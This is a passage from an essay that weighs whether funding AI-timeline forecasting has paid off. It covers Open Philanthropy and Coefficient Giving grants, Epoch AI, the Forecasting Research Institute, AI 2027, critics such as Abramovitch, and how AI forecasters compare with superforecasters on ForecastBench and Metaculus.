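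A researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy grants agreed that a median timeline of about thirty years fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's views in 2020. He or she doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to act on shorter timelines, where they think they can make more difference. Another participant in the discussion estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines, or higher risk, than Yudkowsky attributed to it. Members of Open Philanthropy's circle also seem to have held shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report, according to one participant who knew them at the time.

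The published record fits this fairly well. Open Philanthropy started working on AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says that in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, the funder already saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. In a 2024 reading list, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. Yudkowsky is unimpressed by tolerance of dissent and thinks that funding researchers "just in case" tends to produce papers that do more harm than good.

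The main difficulty in making grants on AI policy was judging whether achieving a goal would help or hurt. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in 2020, Muehlhauser explains that this was often unclear. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser gives the example of a hypothetical grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, for an expected value of 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance that it does 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20. Open Philanthropy could not have worked out which of its policy goals risked doing harm from knowing the year AGI would arrive.

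Slower growth is the most plausible harm. Coefficient Giving now argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. By that reasoning, money in 2020 would have been worth even more, and anyone who accepted a 2050 median had less reason to hurry. But this is speculation about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done. The closest Yudkowsky comes to a specific case is MIRI, whose chances of funding, he remembers staff telling him, would depend on views like Cotra's. Even if he remembers correctly, MIRI might not have received the money if the median had been earlier.

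The clearest effect of Cotra's report was on another forecaster, Kokotajlo. He rejected its forecast, but he went through her spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, and he later led *AI 2027*.

### Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute

Epoch AI says it aims to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. It publishes data that people on different sides of AI policy can use, and a researcher who follows policy in Washington told Epoch AI that all camps trust its work. Some of its funding comes from companies it studies, including OpenAI, which commissioned the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Google DeepMind, which commissioned a report on AI in 2030. Epoch AI discloses its clients and conflicts of interest, which helps readers judge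 its neutrality but doesn't guarantee that it is neutral.

Much of Epoch AI's evidence of influence consists of contacts and mentions. In 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress and British officials, advised the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, and counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports. Two examples come closer to showing an effect on decisions. A German think tank used its database of computing clusters in a report that informed talks with senior policymakers. And Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the company uses a method developed with Epoch AI to understand its internal models, and that this supports many kinds of decisions. The method puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Both examples involve measurement rather than forecasting. Shah was also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, but did not yet know whether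 Google DeepMind would use the results.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have no special skill at forecasting. But they argue that everyone has to rely on educated guesses about AI, and researchers' guesses draw on knowledge of the field. The surveys also show what the profession believes, which is useful when someone claims that only outsiders worry about AI. Journalists and advocates often cite the researchers' estimates of extinction risk, but it is much harder to find a decision that changed because of them.

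The Forecasting Research Institute claims more direct influence. Its chief executive says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed decisions about frontier AI companies' safety policies, which set out what safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. Its studies include forecasts of how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack. A company choosing between safeguards could use these conditional forecasts even if it had no view about AGI. Most of the details of the institute's influence are confidential. Funders can assess the case studies it shares with them, but outsiders cannot check its claims.

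Even if true, the claim doesn't show that the policies got better. One critic replied that the companies' policies are weak and would probably have been similar without the institute. The critic also worried that superforecasters might have made the policies weaker, since in the tournament they gave AI well under a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The institute answered that its work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That agreement is reassuring, although both groups could be wrong.

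### Who read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached people whom few forecasts reach. It inspired popular YouTube videos, and US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. In the same interview, Vance worried that if the US paused AI development, China might not. *AI 2027* warns about this kind of race, but Vance didn't conclude that the US should slow down. It is hard to point to a policy that resulted from his reading it.

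In Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, complained that even willing readers learn little from the story about what to do. She said that it unfolds as if nobody could change it, and that a friend in AI safety had found it discouraging. She would have preferred an account of what drives AI progress and where people could intervene. She also argued that a prominent prediction can help to bring about what it describes. Kokotajlo had told her that he didn't expect to have that much influence. He also said that policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people saw where things were heading by default. Huang asked why the authors hadn't waited to publish the story and the recommendations together.

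AI 2027 may also make later warnings easier to dismiss. One reader of Ord's essay asked why the scenario was set in 2027 when its authors' medians were later. Lifland answered that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the other authors found it plausible. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will remember the title and forget the probabilities.

### The critics of 2026

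Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, for about a year. In 2026 he argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good effectively, that forecasting has produced little demonstrable benefit. Animal welfare groups can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and malaria charities can point to lives saved. Abramovitch knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He compares forecasters to blockchain enthusiasts, who love a tool and look for problems to solve with it. He also thinks forecasting is so enjoyable that people mistake it for useful work.

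The director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects for governments and companies, agrees with much of this but blames the way forecasters work. The director spent years at the UK Treasury and led its team handling the economic response to the war in Ukraine. They say forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that ministers never asked, while senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. Officials are also likely to send back a bare percentage as too technical before it reaches the minister. The director finds forecasting most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why, and considers small gains in accuracy much less important.

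The Swift Centre's director recommends the kind of help the centre offers, and openly resents funders who preferred research and platforms. But the account is specific and comes from someone who wants forecasting to succeed. It also suggests that timeline forecasts face a particular problem in government, because a minister might agree that AGI is likely by 2032 and still not know what to do about it now.

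In reply to Abramovitch, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that forecasters still struggle to fit conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. But he argued that the fair comparison is with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to trace. He added that forecasts already shape many people's careers and the wider debate about AI, so it is worth making them as rigorous as possible.

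The comparison with think tanks is fair, since few of them could pass Abramovitch's test either, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. Career changes are weak evidence of benefit when the forecasts behind them may be wrong. A researcher involved in a forecasting platform for the social sciences suggested a more practical test, which is to find out what share of an organisation's spending goes through teams that use forecasts and then estimate how much the forecasts change those teams' decisions. As a first step, funders could record their plans before seeing a forecast.

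## Is forecasting the best use of the people and money?

Even when a forecast improves a decision, the people who made it could have done other work on AI risk. Because forecasting organisations are small, they take mostly talent, rather than money, away from that work.

Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, and had 21 full-time staff, which comes to about $240,000 per person including all other costs. Open Philanthropy funded forecasting for years before making it an official focus area in February 2024, with two full-time employees. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that the program's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions, but that the team didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's Forecasting Fund gave out $15.9 million, according to a comment on Abramovitch's essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated,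 and We Should Stop Funding It*. That was about 4.5% of what the foundation committed to AI safety, security and training that year.

Coefficient Giving closed the Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including the one for transformative AI. Another comment on the essay suggests that these grants will now have to meet the same criteria as the funds' other grants. If so, grantmakers will be testing the third premise directly.

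Abramovitch puts total spending on forecasting by effective altruist funders at nearly $100 million. The figure is rough, and he has had to correct part of it because the Swift Centre never received the millions he had attributed to it. One of his critics estimates that about $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future goes to forecasting, but reaches that figure only by counting *AI 2027* and METR, which many people would not call forecasting.

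### Should funders have stopped by now?

Abramovitch also uses his comparison with blockchain to criticize funders. He says they paid for platforms, tournaments and even a programming language before asking which problems these would solve. He argues that if forecasts were as useful as their supporters believe, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for prediction markets on important questions.

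He also considers the defence that funding forecasting was a long shot. Some funders deliberately make grants that will probably fail, because one great success would make up for all the failures. Abramovitch accepts that this reasoning could have justified the early grants, but a funder who bets this way has to check for great successes and stop when none appear.

How soon a funder should stop depends on how likely a success was to be visible by now. Suppose a funder starts with a 20% probability that forecasting will eventually produce a success, and thinks such a success would have had a 50% chance of being visible already. Seeing nothing should lower the 20% to 11%. If the chance of seeing it was 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute is little more than three years old and says that much of its influence is confidential, so 50% is more reasonable than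 90%. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which has also made forecasting grants, thinks it is much too early to tell. But funders can't accept confidentiality as an explanation indefinitely, because then a lack of results would never count against the field.

In another reply to Abramovitch, a commenter argued that money already spent is irrelevant. If $100 million has produced only $10 million of value, and another $10 million would raise that to $30 million, the funder should spend it. The arithmetic is right, but the poor record is also evidence about how much value the next $10 million would produce. The commenter thinks forecasts still need to reach officials in a form they can use, and points out that seat belts also needed a push before people adopted them. Abramovitch answered that investors should run from a start-up that blames its marketing for poor results.

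The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive makes the simpler argument that governments and philanthropists are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose beliefs about AI to trust. At $16 million a year, forecasting would pay for itself if it made the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026 about 1.6% more effective.

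That is a low standard for the field as a whole, but a newcomer has to add something that existing forecasters don't already provide. One writer on the EA Forum argues that forecasting research produces its value early, while promising work on a solution stays productive for longer. This seems right for AI timelines, because once funders know roughly when to expect AGI, moving the median estimate by a year will rarely change their plans.

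The comparison with think tanks also becomes less reliable once forecasters defend their work mainly by its value for AI. Another critic noted that the chief executive's reply would have little content without its AI examples, and concluded that forecasting should compete with everything else in AI safety. The chief executive broadly agreed. Most of the institute's funding goes to AI questions or to automating forecasting, and he would like funders to treat "AI measurement" as a field alongside AI governance and technical safety research. By that standard, a forecaster who could instead secure a company's models against theft or draft a good law has to do more than match a typical think tank.

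### Does forecasting find talent?

Some supporters value forecasting because it helps identify talented people. Joel Becker was a top trader on Manifold before working on METR's studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and Lifland was a forecaster before helping to write *AI 2027*. Abramovitch suspects that such people would have done well anyway, and that forecasting merely attracted them. A lawyer replied that Epoch AI would never have taken an interest in them without their strong record on Metaculus. This is a clearer example of forecasting bringing someone to an employer's attention, though Abramovitch objected that it led to more forecasting.

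Lifland's own estimate weakens the talent argument. He guesses that very roughly 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff would become superforecasters if they put in the time. A good forecasting score may therefore not be a sign of rare talent among people already in AI safety, though tournaments may still find outsiders like the lawyer. His estimate also means that many good forecasters could do other useful work.

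### What forecasters say about their own field

Lifland, who is also a member of Samotsvety, wrote in the discussion of *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) that most of the foundation's forecasting grants, leaving aside those to organisations like Epoch AI, looked much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He found the visible impact of Metaculus and INFER, another forecasting platform, underwhelming for the money, and doubted that private influence made up for it. He had been somewhat addicted to two forecasting platforms himself, and wasn't sure they were worth the time people spent on them.

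Lifland helps run the yearly AI forecasting survey and has modest aims for it. It is meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to find out who predicts it well. He says it isn't meant to produce forecasts that directly inform important decisions. The 2026 edition took him 18 hours to set up, and others perhaps 20 to 60 more, and he still found it a borderline use of time. He also worries that people read too much into high rankings based on so few questions. He is more excited by work like *AI 2027*, which he thinks is valuable mainly for offering new ways of thinking about the problem. He has an obvious stake in that view, but he also changed jobs because of it.

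Sempere (2023), a member of Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The questions are often a problem too. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* is also by a forecaster, who wouldn't have based an important decision on the forecasts from a well-funded tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy ran with Metaculus. The forecaster thinks that even enthusiastic organisations struggle to get forecasts they can act on.

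Metaculus can make a good case for its accuracy, since its community forecast has ranked among the ten best on its own site in every two-year period since 2016. But a user who posts questions there because they want to know the answers says the results rarely change their mind, because too few people forecast on their questions. A forecaster at the Swift Centre likes Metaculus but thinks it has used a lot of money in five years without clearly changing much.

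The Founders Pledge researcher, who is also a superforecaster, shares the Swift Centre director's doubts about small gains in accuracy. The researcher knows of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. While looking into a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, the researcher found that almost everyone valued the process of making a forecast more than the number. If most of the value is in the process, AI systems that produce good probabilities will replace only part of a forecaster's work.

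### How good are AI forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so the systems can't have learned them in training. Some questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction platforms and concern events that a simple trend may not predict. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best AI system was 0.017 points behind superforecasters on a difficulty-adjusted version of the squared-error score, and projects parity around November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported parity for its own system.

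In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The data therefore don't show that either is more accurate, though they don't prove that the two are equal.

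Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, calls the comparison unfair in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them with little chance to update and largely alone, although teams usually do better than individuals. The newest AI systems have also answered none of the same questions as the original superforecasters, so the comparison depends entirely on the institute's adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

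Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price. But those forecasters included the superforecasters, who came close, as did Cassi AI's system. A good score on these questions may therefore be weak evidence of independent judgment, whether the forecaster is a person or a machine.

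Metaculus avoids the worst of these problems by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, while hiding the people's forecasts from the AI systems. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers early 2026, ten of its Pro Forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the human team's. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, so the humans typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the AI team did. In spring 2026 the AI team averaged −1.25, so the humans gave it about 1% more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten Pros still beat every AI system individually.

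By November, Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, and thinks general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. Hiring people to estimate the probability of an ordinary short-term event will soon be hard to justify, even if Good Judgment's best teams keep a small lead.

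### Where AI forecasters are still weak

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander talked to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a better test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next AI models will be dangerous. If they are, a strict safety law passes with 80% probability and cuts the risk of a serious accident from 40% to 20%. If they aren't, the law passes with 20% probability and cuts the risk from 4% to 2%. The law halves the risk in either case, but someone who compared the forecasts with and without it would conclude that it increases the risk. The probability of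 an accident is about 16% if the law passes and 11% if it doesn't, because legislators mostly pass the law when the models are dangerous.

The remedy is to forecast accidents separately for dangerous and safe models, with and without the law. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method is hard to study because nobody can rerun history without the law. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Success in a game would be encouraging but wouldn't show that a system had included the right factors in a real-world forecast.

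AI progress is the other weak point. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Some experts don't think AI is a special case for forecasting. But an AI system that learns from human forecasts and past trends may well make the same errors, so matching human forecasters on elections and interest rates is little reason to trust its predicted date for AGI.

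### The work left for people

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. He sees this as a reason to invest, because policy researchers could ask exactly what they want to know and upload confidential documents that no public platform could use. Abramovitch instead says that if AI systems will soon make the forecasts, people can relax and let them.

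Abramovitch is probably right about people whose main skill is answering tournament questions. Anyone who takes up 80,000 Hours' advice by training for that would be learning a skill just as it becomes much less valuable. But as answers become easier to get, it becomes more important to ask about choices that somebody has to make. Good Judgment gets its topics from decision-makers for this reason.

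AI forecasters also need data. Metaculus surveyed the people who build them and concluded that better research will probably help more than better reasoning. Some of the most useful facts about AI aren't online until somebody collects them. Epoch AI, for example, tracks data centres using satellite images and building permits. Timeline models need this kind of data too. Lifland's team takes its estimate of recent software progress from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, but still has to decide how that progress affects the date when AI could replace a programmer. AI systems may take over parts of this work, but nobody has shown that they do it well.

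Work inside institutions may be the hardest to automate, because officials have to trust the person who brings them a forecast and be willing to explain what they would do differently. The Swift Centre's director thinks funders have neglected this work. The centre earns most of its income from clients, which is some evidence that they find its help useful. In 2026 it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, and its director was about to join an influential government committee temporarily to improve the committee's forecasting. People doing these jobs don't need a high score on Metaculus, and a high score wouldn't be enough unless they also knew how a department makes decisions.
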